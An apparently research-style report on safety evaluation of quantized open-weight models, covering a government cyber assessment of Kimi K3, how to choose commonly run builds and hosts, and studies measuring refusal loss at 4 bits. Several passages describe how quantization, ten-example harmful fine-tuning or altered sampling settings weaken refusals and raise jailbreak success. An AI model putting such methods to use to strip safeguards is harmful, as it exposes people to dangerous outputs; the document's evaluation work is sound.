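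*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American institutes, came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. The institutes ran a selective set of cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but they do not describe that setup.

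Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone, so the estimate has a wider confidence interval than their estimates for the other models. They do not report reproducing any of Moonshot's scores. They report that the model attempted exploit development and offensive operations when asked, but they give no refusal rate on a fixed list of requests.

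It is unclear how far these early results apply to the downloadable version. Small differences between such reports also need careful interpretation. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. The institutes don't explain the difference.

### When the original is already 4-bit

Several recent models have no 16-bit version available to download, although people often assume that the developer's "full precision" version is 16-bit. Most of these models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many blocks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. The experts hold most of the weights, so developers save the most memory by compressing them and can leave the rest at higher precision.

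OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss with its expert weights in MXFP4. In gpt-oss-120b, the blocks that contain the experts hold 114.7 of the 116.8 billion parameters. OpenAI's checkpoint is about 65 GB, which matches storing these blocks at MXFP4's 4.25 bits per weight and the remaining parameters at 16 bits. Converting the checkpoint to BF16 would increase its size to about 234 GB without changing the weight values, so testing the converted file would not test a more precise model.

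Moonshot similarly used quantization-aware training to prepare Kimi K2 Thinking's experts for 4-bit integers, and it reports all the model's benchmark results in that format. People who want an FP8 or BF16 copy have to unpack the 4-bit weights. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks models, K2 Thinking takes up about 594 GB, while the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct, with the same number of parameters in FP8, takes up just over 1 TB. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also describes 4-bit quantization-aware training for the experts. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) lists MiniMax-M3.1-Flash among models released with quantized weights.

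| Model | Format of the released weights | Safety results from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (2025) | Experts in MXFP4 | Disallowed-content and jailbreak tests in the model card |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | Experts in 4-bit integers | None in the model card |
| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | Routed experts in MXFP4 | None in the model card |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | MXFP4, with 8-bit activations | None in the model card |

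The format of the activations, the intermediate values that a network computes while it runs, can also affect results. NVIDIA has converted a version of DeepSeek V4 to its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, by rewriting the scales and adding new calibration for the activations while leaving the 4-bit weights unchanged. DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash natively combines 4-bit expert weights with 8-bit activations, and *VR-SparseQuant* tests it with 4-bit activations so that it runs faster on new hardware. On gpt-oss-20b, the same change to the activations lowered GPQA accuracy, though the paper's method recovered much of the loss. Two laboratories can therefore get different results from identical weights, so a description of developer precision should name the formats of both the weights and the activations.

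Some developers release several official versions of a model. Google offers Gemma 4 as unquantized checkpoints, as Q4_0 files, and in a format for phones that mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). "Developer precision" could mean any of these, so anyone citing a safety result for Gemma 4 should check which version it describes.

If a model is released in 4-bit form, a faithful 4-bit copy matches the original, but people can still compress the model further or round it differently. vessl's build of Kimi K3 replaces Moonshot's MXFP4 weights with 4-bit integers, with 128 weights sharing a scale instead of 32. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) compresses most of the experts in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 2 or 3 bits so the model runs on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. It sets the bit widths by comparing the model's internal values with those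 from the original 4-bit experts, so the high-precision reference is a 4-bit model.

### Developers' safety tests of their own formats

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the clearest case of a developer checking refusals in a low-precision release. OpenAI tested both models on requests for disallowed content and known jailbreaks, and they generally performed about as well as its closed model o4-mini. The model card doesn't list a separate format for these tests, but OpenAI post-trained and released the models with their expert weights in MXFP4, so the results presumably apply to the weights that people download.

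DeepSeek's official V4 documentation (2026) contains no safety tests and names no number format, and the technical report has no section on safety testing. The Kimi K3 model card that vessl reproduces gives refusal figures only for competing models. Because refusals can lower a score, Moonshot counts how many of 80 tasks in its coding benchmark Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 refused or passed to a fallback.

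Outside evaluators have partly filled this gap. CAISI's July report includes DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in its safeguard tests, although it states the format only for GLM-5.2. For most of these models, then, evaluators have no developer results to compare with a quantized build's refusals, so they have to test the original themselves.

### Choosing this target

Testing at the served precision lets evaluators treat open and closed models alike. CAISI reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so it had to accept the number format those companies used. Running GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's apparent serving precision follows the same rule. If CAISI had required 16 bits for every model, it would have had to leave out the closed models, and the requirement would have been meaningless for gpt-oss.

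Testing at the developer's serving precision also needs less hardware than testing a 16-bit original when the developer serves a lower precision. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take about 1.49 TB in BF16 and half that in FP8. Kimi K3 at 4.25 bits per weight also needs about 1.49 TB, and vessl reports that it does not fit on a server with eight H200 processors. By that measure, CAISI would have needed at least two such servers for each BF16 copy of GLM-5.2.

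Running a model at the developer's precision can still be too expensive for smaller laboratories. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used third-party 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 because they fit in the available memory. Using such copies is a reasonable compromise as long as the conclusions name the build tested. It is less suitable for a government assessment that others will cite as a description of the model.

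The third advantage is a fixed reference point, though it may not be the right one for every later comparison. According to its Hugging Face page, the 4-bit GLM-5.2 build whose index file needed correcting is based directly on Z.ai's FP8 version, which CAISI tested. CAISI did not test the BF16 version, so it has no results for the original of a GGUF file made from the BF16 weights. An evaluator who expects others to build on the results could run a small set of capability and refusal prompts on both official versions.

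According to the same page, the 4-bit build inherits the capabilities and limitations of GLM-5.2. CAISI's FP8 results make this plausible for capability but don't establish it, and they support it even less for refusal. They also can't show how the model behaves on other companies' servers or after someone has removed its refusals. Even on its own chat site, Moonshot gives K2 Thinking fewer tools and steps than in its benchmark setup, and it warns that users' results may not match the published scores.

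## Finding out which builds people run

There seems to be no public count of how many people run each build of an open-weight model. An evaluator who wants to test common deployments has to infer which ones are common from download counts, surveys of consumer hardware, the files that local programs fetch by default, and the services that hosting companies sell.

### What local programs fetch by default

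Ollama is a free program that downloads and runs a model with one command. A model's name can end in a tag, which typically gives its size or quantization. If the user leaves the tag out, Ollama uses "latest", according to documentation on Mintlify. Most casual users probably leave it out, so the file behind "latest" is a good first guess at a build that many people run.

The sizes of these files show that they are quantized. In Ollama's (2025) December documentation, the standard command for Gemma 3 downloads the 4-billion-parameter version as a 3.3 GB file, whereas 16-bit weights would take about 8 GB. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives 15 GB for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, or 5.0 bits per weight. The vendor guide *Best Ollama Models (2026)* (Morph, 2026) lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 at 43 GB in November 2026, or 4.9 bits per weight.

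The last two figures fit Q4_K_M, but other recipes produce files of similar size. The evaluator can read the format from the GGUF file itself. They should also save the file's checksum, because "latest" may point to a different file next month.

LM Studio, a desktop program for the same purpose, highlights a recommended choice for the user's hardware, according to Hugging Face's guide. Staff-picked models often come in several variants, such as GGUF or MLX (a format for Apple computers), or 4, 6 and 8 bits, according to the release notes for LM Studio 0.3.28. There is no single default, so two people who accept the recommendation for the same model can end up with different builds. An evaluator can specify a machine, such as a PC with an 8 GB graphics card, and test what LM Studio recommends on it.

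Defaults show what people get if they change nothing, but not how many people change something. Ollama's download counts don't help much because they combine all of a model's tags. One undated Ollama listing showed 10.9 million downloads for Llama 3 across 68 tags. Morph reported 119.8 million for Llama 3.1, the most downloaded model in November.

### Download counts on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts most third-party quantized copies, and an evaluator can use its counts to compare the people and companies who make them. The table shows counts for three models. Bartowski is an individual user, and Unsloth is an American company.

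| Original model | Who published the quantized copy | Downloads | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | bartowski | 3,532,052 | 7 January |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | LM Studio Community | 495,062 | 7 January |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Unsloth | 2,376,056 | 28 January |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | LM Studio Community | 765,002 | 23 January |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | bartowski | 160,000 | mid-June |
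| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MLX Community | 20,000 | mid-June |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | hugging-quants | 18,000 | mid-June |

The January figures come from a dataset on Hugging Face and appear to be all-time totals. The June figures come from a list of models on Hugging Face and probably cover only the previous month, so the two sets aren't comparable.

These download counts are per repository, and a repository can contain many builds. Bartowski's repositories usually offer a range of bit widths, while the hugging-quants repository in the table is named for a single format, Q4_K_M. If bartowski's 160,000 downloads were spread over a dozen files, the most popular file might not have many more downloads than the hugging-quants build.

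Two publishers may also offer the same person's work. LM Studio Community's page for *Qwen3 4B GGUF* credits bartowski with the quantization and lists the version of llama.cpp used to make it. An evaluator who tested both that copy and bartowski's own would be testing only one person's quantizations, even though both repositories are popular.

The counting method adds further errors. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests to its servers for certain files. According to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, every .gguf file in a GGUF repository counts, and so do requests that only retrieve information about a file. Someone who tries three sizes of a model adds three to the count, and an automated script can add one every time it runs. A company that downloads a file once and serves it to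 ten thousand employees also adds one. Another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, reports all-time totals that fell from one day to the next, and a reply there suggests treating such drops as revisions.

Download counts still help narrow down which builds to test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue (2026), counted 176,000 public GGUF models in May, more than anyone could test. But the 200 most popular models of all kinds receive 49.6% of downloads, and about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each (Hugging Face, 2026).

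### Evidence of copies in use

Internet scans can find running copies of a model. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security firm SentinelLABS with Censys, which maps internet-connected devices, found about 175,000 computers running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. A persistent core of 23,000 generated most of the activity. Nearly half of the computers were set up to let the model call tools, so a test of a common build should cover tool use as well as chat.

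These scans miss most private use. Ollama accepts requests only from its own computer unless the owner changes a setting, according to TechInformed. The scans therefore cover only people who opened their copy to the internet, perhaps often by mistake, and these people may not choose the same builds as everyone else. The scans also miss models running inside company networks, and Hugging Face can't track those models after the first download.

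### Surveys of consumer hardware

A hardware survey can rule builds out, because people can't run a model that doesn't fit on their machine. The largest regular one is probably the monthly survey by Steam, Valve's computer game store. In November 2026, 35.01% of participants had 8 GB of graphics memory, 20.81% had 12 GB, 17.07% had 16 GB and 2.32% had 24 GB, according to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). At 5 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model fits on an 8 GB card. Ollama's build of Gemma 4 31B, which Morph lists at 20 GB, needs a 24 GB card, so few participants could run it entirely on their graphics card. The others could keep part of the model in ordinary memory, but it would run more slowly.

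The monthly figures are unstable. In November the 8 GB share rose by 8.09 percentage points, the 16 GB share fell by 9.28, and the 24 GB share fell from 5.40% to 2.32%. A change in who took part, or in how Valve counts, seems a more likely cause than the rapid spread of new cards, which is IT之家's explanation. For that explanation to hold, more than half of the people with 24 GB cards would have had to replace them with smaller ones within a month, which is hard to believe.

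Both have happened before. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that an influx of Chinese players apparently skewed September's results, which reversed in October. In February, PC Gamer (2026) reported that Valve had fixed an error in how the survey recorded some cards' memory. HotHardware suspects that July's 16 GB share, 25.90%, included many computers whose graphics chips share the main memory. The 8 GB share was 25.32% that month, so an evaluator can only estimate it at about 25% to 35%.

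The survey also covers gamers, who may not resemble the people who run language models. Only 2.25% of November's participants used macOS, yet the MLX build of Llama 3.2 in the table above, which is only for Apple computers, was downloaded slightly more often than the hugging-quants build.

### Hosted copies

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. They send requests to a hosting company, directly or through an app, and that company chooses the configuration. Hosted copies are a second common kind of deployment, and probably the main one for the largest models, since a model like Kimi K3 won't fit on any home computer.

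Only some hosts declare the number format they use. In its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis says it is still moving towards full disclosure of the quantization behind the services it measures. Even a complete list of formats would leave out much of what determines a host's results. Hosts of gpt-oss-120b all start from the same 4-bit weights, but their scores differ widely.

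Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index in August to measure such differences. (An endpoint is the address to which users send requests for one hosted version of a model.) As Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes, the company first runs the official weights itself, at the developer's recommended settings, as a reference. For gpt-oss-120b, the reference keeps the experts in MXFP4 and the attention layers in BF16. It then gives the reference and every endpoint the same three tests:

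- 500 tasks that require the model to call tools correctly, repeated 3 times
- 250 hard academic questions, repeated 10 times
- 25 questions about long documents, with around 100,000 tokens of input each, repeated 10 times

Each endpoint runs at its highest reasoning level and its maximum output length. If *t*, *h* and *d* are its accuracies on the three tests and *t*₀, *h*₀ and *d*₀ are the reference's, the index is

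100% × (*t*/*t*₀ + *h*/*h*₀ + *d*/*d*₀) ÷ 3.

The company also calculates a 95% confidence interval from the variation between repeats, including repeats of the reference. An endpoint counts as different from the reference only if this interval excludes 100%.

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts. Their scores ranged from 78% of the reference for Google Vertex to 104% for Amazon Bedrock, with a median of 98%. Ten of the 15 scored between 97% and 104%, so most hosts reproduce the model fairly well, but a few do not. Scores in an early-August edition, *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, ranged from 70% to 101%, but it used an earlier version of the index, so the change doesn't prove that hosts improved. In that edition, DeepInfra's standard endpoint scored 97% and its "Turbo" endpoint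 84%, so the company's name isn't enough to identify the configuration.

An index that averages three tests can hide a serious fault in one of them. Some hosts scored 22% on the tool-calling test when the reference scored 37%, which is 59.5% of the reference score. A host with that result and perfect matches on the other two tests would have an index of (59.5 + 100 + 100) ÷ 3 = 86.5%. Anyone measuring cyber capability, which depends heavily on tools, should look at the score for each test.

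### Why the declared bit width is not enough

Artificial Analysis attributes much of the spread for gpt-oss-120b to causes other than rounding: hosts read and format tool calls differently, some cut long documents short, and some produce far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested level. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference score or less on the academic questions, because the limit cut the model off before it finished reasoning.

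An episode from August 2025 separates the effect of the software from that of the weights more clearly. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reported an earlier comparison in which Artificial Analysis ran a 30-problem mathematics competition 32 times on each host. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3% (28 problems), while Microsoft Azure had 80.0% (24 problems). A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, a program for serving models, which ignored the requested reasoning level and used "medium" for everything. Within days Azure was at 93.3%, though its declared bit width would have been the same before and after the fix.

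Compression can also affect scores. CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed versions of open models, had the lowest score in that comparison, 36.7%. Willison suggests that the compression partly explains the result, though nobody tested it separately from the rest of CompactifAI's setup.

OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* gives hosts and their customers a way to look for such faults. First, a script sends requests that require tools and checks whether the model called the right tool and whether the replies have the correct structure. A good result is no invalid requests and more than 90% on two measures, conventionally defined as the share of tasks solved in at least one of several attempts and the share solved in all of them. OpenAI calls this a smoke test, meaning it catches major problems but doesn't guarantee accuracy. The second step is to run AIME, GPQA and HealthBench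 (a test of medical conversations) and compare the results with OpenAI's own.

The guide also describes two steps where hosts tend to make mistakes. A host has to convert each request into the prompt format that gpt-oss learned in training. When the model calls a tool while reasoning, the host also has to return that reasoning to the model along with the tool's result, until the model gives its final answer. Mistakes in either step can make the model perform worse even though its weights are unchanged.

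Neither OpenAI's checks nor the index measures refusal of harmful requests. Gpt-oss reasons about safety rules before it answers, so a host that shortens the reasoning might also change what the model refuses, even if the host scores 100% on the index. An evaluator has to test refusals on the endpoint directly.

### A rule for choosing common builds

Since the evidence doesn't give shares of use, a simple rule that others can repeat is better than an elaborate estimate. For a model that people run both at home and through hosts, three configurations are a reasonable minimum:

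1. **The default build of the main local tool.** This currently means the file that Ollama fetches when the user gives no tag. Ollama is a practical choice because it has one default per model, although there seems to be no public figure that compares its use with LM Studio's.
2. **The most downloaded alternative from a different quantizer.** The evaluator should check the repository's description to see who made the files. If it contains several builds, Q4_K_M is a sensible choice because the sample commands on such pages often use it.
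3. **One hosted endpoint.** If the intended readers use a particular host, the evaluator should test that one. Otherwise a host near the median of the index is the best guess at a typical one. An endpoint that fails OpenAI's checks still shows what its customers get, but the report should attribute the result to the host and not to the model.

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in June 2026, the rule would have selected Ollama's default file, bartowski's Q4_K_M and one host. For a model too large for home computers, a second host should replace the local builds.

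The evaluator should check the choice again just before publication, and repeat the selection if any of the following has happened:

- The checksum of Ollama's default file has changed, or another program has clearly become more popular.
- Another quantizer has had more downloads over the past month. All-time totals are less useful here because they favor older repositories.
- The developer has released its own quantized build, as Google did for Gemma.
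- Several months of hardware surveys, not just one, show that typical machines can run larger builds.
- The host has changed its software, number format or limits. To catch an unannounced change, the evaluator should run a few fixed prompts on the first and last days of testing and compare the results.

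## What studies find when refusal is tested at 4 bits

Several researchers have compared how often 4-bit builds and their originals refuse harmful requests. Their results range from no clear change to a drop of 68 percentage points in one build's refusal rate. Most of the studies are preprints about small models, and the largest drops in refusal come with important caveats.

### Text quality and refusal

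Publishers of quantized models can quickly check whether a build still writes well. Kadadekar tested whether such builds also still refuse as before, using six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters at seven levels of GGUF precision and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, with six serving as baselines for the other 45, which were quantized. It ran 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts on each build. The safety prompts included openly harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions about truthfulness and social bias.

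One of the quality measures is BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. The study classes a build as a hidden danger if its quality is no more than 2 points below the baseline's while its refusal rate is at least 10 points below. For a near-hidden danger, quality may be up to 5 points lower. A build whose quality collapses along with its refusals belongs to neither group, because an ordinary quality check would reject it. The table lists the nine hidden dangers and the one near-hidden danger. (Q3_K_S and Q2_K are 3-bit and 2-bit GGUF formats.)

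| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
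| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K (near-hidden) | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds appear here. Two others, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals. Only the remaining two, both of Qwen2.5 7B, avoided both kinds of failure.

The table includes none of the six Q4_K_M builds. Their refusal rates, as scored by a judge model, all stayed within 2.73 points of the baseline, while the largest changes were 56.82 points among AWQ builds and 51.36 among GPTQ builds. Kadadekar still rejected one of the Q4_K_M builds after further safety checks and advises against approving the format without testing. Bit width alone can hardly explain the difference, since Q4_K_M uses only about half a bit more per weight than AWQ or GPTQ.

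The study also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across the formats of each model. All 36 pairings were positive in some models and negative in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because mixed signs are expected if quality and safety are unrelated. A given pairing would then have the same sign in all six models only 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3% of the time. The result does rule out a strong relationship that holds for every model, which would be needed to justify skipping the refusal test.

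### How solid the large losses are

For AWQ, GPTQ and Q3_K_S, the largest refusal loss in the table is bigger than any change in the judge's labels for the same format. The table's figures seem to come from a program that searches replies for typical refusal phrases. Such a program misses refusals in unusual words, and it can count a reply as a refusal when the model apologizes and then helps. On Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M, the refusal rates from the phrase search and the judge differed by 65.45 points. For Q3_K_S, the judge's labels showed no change above 8.18 points in any model, so by those labels the Llama build in the table would fall below the 10-point cutoff.

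The judge was Google's Gemma 3 12B. To check its labels, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers. The two models agreed on 89.9% overall and on 91.1% of the answers to plainly harmful requests. Sonnet was stricter about harmful content that comes with a disclaimer. According to the paper, none of the ten builds changed category under Sonnet's labels, which is hard to reconcile with Gemma's figure for Q3_K_S. No person checked either set of labels, so the two judges may share some mistakes.

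Sampling error matters only for the smaller losses. Every refusal change in the table is a multiple of 1/220, so each rate probably comes from 220 prompts. If the results of the two builds are independent, the standard error of their difference is at most

√(2 × 0.25 ÷ 220) = 4.8 points.

Falls of more than 50 points are far beyond that. Falls of 11 to 14 points are between two and three standard errors, which is less convincing given that they are among the largest changes in 45 builds.

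Differences in software could explain part of the gap between Q4_K_M and the other two formats. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama, the AWQ builds in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds in AutoGPTQ. Two of the six models apparently had an 8-bit GGUF file as their baseline, so their AWQ and GPTQ builds differed from it in software as well as in rounding. A program that formats prompts differently could weaken refusals by itself. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) cite evidence that departing from a model's chat template works as a jailbreak. The two builds with the largest refusal losses also gained more than 8 points of BERTScore. Rounding would not normally improve answers that much, which suggests that something else had changed too. Running the original and every build in the same software would show whether software contributed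 to the gap.

### A screen based on refusal wording

Kadadekar noticed that builds which refuse less also tend to word their remaining refusals differently. The originals often begin with the same stock sentence, while the damaged builds use many openings and write longer refusals. The Refusal Template Stability Index turns this observation into a score based on four features of a build's refusals:

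- the share that begins with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
- their average length

For each feature, the evaluator calculates the change from the baseline, ignores its sign and rescales it to between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest change among the builds in the study. With *d*₁ to *d*₄ for the rescaled changes, the score is

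*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄.

Each feature's weight *w* is proportional to how strongly the feature correlates with the loss of refusals. The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.43. The share of its refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

At a cutoff of 0.10, the screen classed 23 of the 45 builds as low-risk and flagged the other 22 for direct safety testing, including all ten in the table above. The best single feature, the number of different openings, flagged nine of those ten with a low-risk group of the same size.

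These results come from the same data used to build the screen. Kadadekar also recalculated the weights 45 times, leaving out one build each time and then scoring it, and all ten dangerous builds again scored above the cutoff. But the features and cutoff were still chosen using the full set. Even without that problem, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Kadadekar says that anyone who uses the index with other software or larger models has to recalibrate it.

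The screen also saves little work. An evaluator has to send harmful prompts to both the original and the build before there are any refusals to compare, and by then only the judging remains. Kadadekar paid about $25 to have Sonnet relabel all 11,470 answers, so it makes more sense to count the refusals directly.

Examining the network's internal activity was less informative than examining the wording. The direction in that activity that mediates refusal was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Its cosine similarity to the original model's direction was above 0.97, where 1 would mean the directions were identical.

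### Quantizers that also train the model

Some quantization methods train the model as well as rounding it, and the examples they train on can affect refusal more than the number of bits does. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. AWQ involves no training, AQLM fine-tunes the model after compressing it, LLM-QAT trains all the weights while simulating the rounding, and QLoRA trains a small set of additional weights.

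The researchers used sets of ten examples for the three methods that involve training. One set contained ordinary conversations, another paired harmful instructions with harmful answers, and a third contained no openly toxic instructions but taught the model to do whatever it was asked. They then tested the models on AdvBench, a standard list of plainly harmful requests, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of those requests that a model carries out. Llama's rate before quantization was 0.3%.

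| Method (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | 8-bit, ordinary examples | 4-bit, ordinary examples | 4-bit, harmful examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 85.3% |

Ten harmful examples were enough to make Llama comply with most requests. Gemma's compliance rate rose from 9.2% to 21–39% with ordinary examples at 4 bits and to 53–61% with harmful ones. Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its tables by up to 14.6 points, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

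The training probably caused most of the rise in success rates, although Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization compromises safety. Rounding to 8 bits produces a far smaller error than rounding to 4, yet the success rates are almost the same. The paper also cites earlier work in which slight fine-tuning weakened the refusals of full-precision models. A 16-bit copy trained on the same ten examples would show how much of the rise comes from rounding. Until someone runs that comparison, these figures are better evidence about builds that involve fine-tuning than about the GGUF files most people download.

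Quantization does not account for all of the rise from 0.3% to the 42.4% attack success rate that the paper reports for the 4-bit AWQ build of Llama. The researchers measured AWQ under altered sampling settings that weaken refusals by themselves, and the unquantized Llama reached 18–30% under the same settings. When each setting is compared separately, 4-bit AWQ added 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points for Llama and 5.7 to 7.5 for Gemma. The 8-bit AWQ build of Llama added nearly as much, 3.4 to 15.9 points, which is surprising for such mild rounding.

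The paper's main contribution is a way to repair a quantized build. The researchers give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, and then train the quantized model to prefer the original's answers to its own. To preserve other abilities, they change only the weights that matter most for safety. They estimate a weight's importance as the size of the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss, which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were removed. The repaired weights are

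*Q* = *Q*₀ + quantize(*M* ⊙ *AB*),

where *Q*₀ holds the quantized weights, *A* and *B* are two small matrices that the training adjusts, and *M* contains a 1 for each weight it may change and a 0 for the rest.

In a 4-bit Llama build with a 42.2% success rate, changing the most important 60% of the weights reduced the rate to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours of GPU time. Changing all the weights reduced it to 1.6% but took 2.1 hours. Changing only the top 20% left the rate at 13.9%, so the behavior doesn't seem to depend on just a few weights. For AWQ, keeping the important weights at 16 bits, without training, brought the success rate back to roughly the original's. Both repairs change the build's weights, so the repaired build needs its own refusal test.

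### Small changes and broken replies

Other studies find much less damage. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ. It used six temperatures, from 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, to 1, where its choices are more random. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations (about 2,000 per configuration).

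At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear losses were mainly in SmolLM3-3B, which was the easiest to attack before quantization and whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Kadadekar found hidden dangers in three of five AWQ builds, so the two studies disagree about AWQ. Every 4-bit build used AWQ and every 8-bit build used GPTQ, so it's unclear from this design whether 4-bit GPTQ would have done worse.

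Temperature had a larger effect on individual decisions than on averages. At a temperature of 1, up to 53.0% of decisions flipped among vulnerable models, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. Prasad and Pal also tested whether quantization and high temperature together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, which would give a positive value on their index. The values ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and were mostly negative, so the two risks don't appear to compound.

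Kaya describes an earlier audit of 66 quantized variants that used human labels to check the judge and found no quantization method consistently safest. Kaya's own controlled study found opposite changes in two small models.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, report a rise in unsafe answers from Qwen3-4B that could easily be chance. They used 300 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models decline unsafe requests, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. The original fulfilled 14.67% of them and a simple 4-bit integer build 19.00%. If the two samples are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

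√((0.1467 × 0.8533 + 0.19 × 0.81) ÷ 300) = 3.05 points,

so the 4.33-point rise is about 1.4 standard errors. The AWQ build moved almost as far in the other direction, to 11.00%. The evidence is stronger on DeceptionBench, which measures whether a model goes along with requests to deceive. There the 4-bit integer build rose from 42.67% to 53.67%, or about 2.7 standard errors.

The results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show how a broken model can look unsafe. Its fulfillment rate on 450 SORRY-Bench requests rose from 56.67% to 77.56% in the 4-bit integer build, but its share of incoherent replies also rose, from 3.11% to 42%. Agnihotri and colleagues counted a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. Asked for an insult, the build did not refuse but produced a useless loop of sentences about "insinuating".

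By the published figures, coherent compliance rose by at most 4.4 points and may well have fallen. Because 42% of the 4-bit build's replies were incoherent, at most 58% can have been both coherent and compliant. For the original model, that share was at least 56.67 − 3.11 = 53.56%. An ordinary quality check would have revealed the problem, because the build's score on a programming test fell from 41.46% to 9.15%.

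### Bias and answers that flip

Quantization can also disturb other behavior that developers try to train in, such as avoiding stereotypes. Ferrara found that refusals persisted after quantization but stereotypes appeared in open-ended answers, so a refusal test would have missed the problem.

Hua and colleagues examined social bias on a larger scale. They made five quantized builds of each of ten models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and collected 5.1 million responses on 13 datasets. Most of the datasets offer fixed answer choices, such as a stereotype, its opposite and "can't be determined". The researchers compared each build's answers with the original model's and counted how many switched between biased and unbiased.

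The answer switched in up to 21% of cases, although the average bias score did not change significantly. The switches went both ways and largely canceled out. If 11 of 100 answers become biased and 10 become unbiased, 21 answers have changed but the bias rate rises by only 1 point. This report uses *label churn* to mean the share of prompts whose judged label changes between two builds. Label churn was four to six times as high at 4 bits as at 8 bits.

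Quantization most often changed answers about which the original model was uncertain. When the model had spread its probability fairly evenly over the options, 10–20% of answers changed, compared with fewer than 2% on most datasets when it was confident. Hua and colleagues also trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, and more answers changed, which supports a causal link between uncertainty and changed answers.

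Averages can hide changes for particular groups. In the most extreme cases, bias worsened by 18.6% for one social group and improved by 14.1% for another. Similarly, a build with a steady overall refusal rate might refuse fewer requests for help with cyberattacks and more questions about medicine than before. None of the refusal studies above reports enough detail by topic to rule this out.

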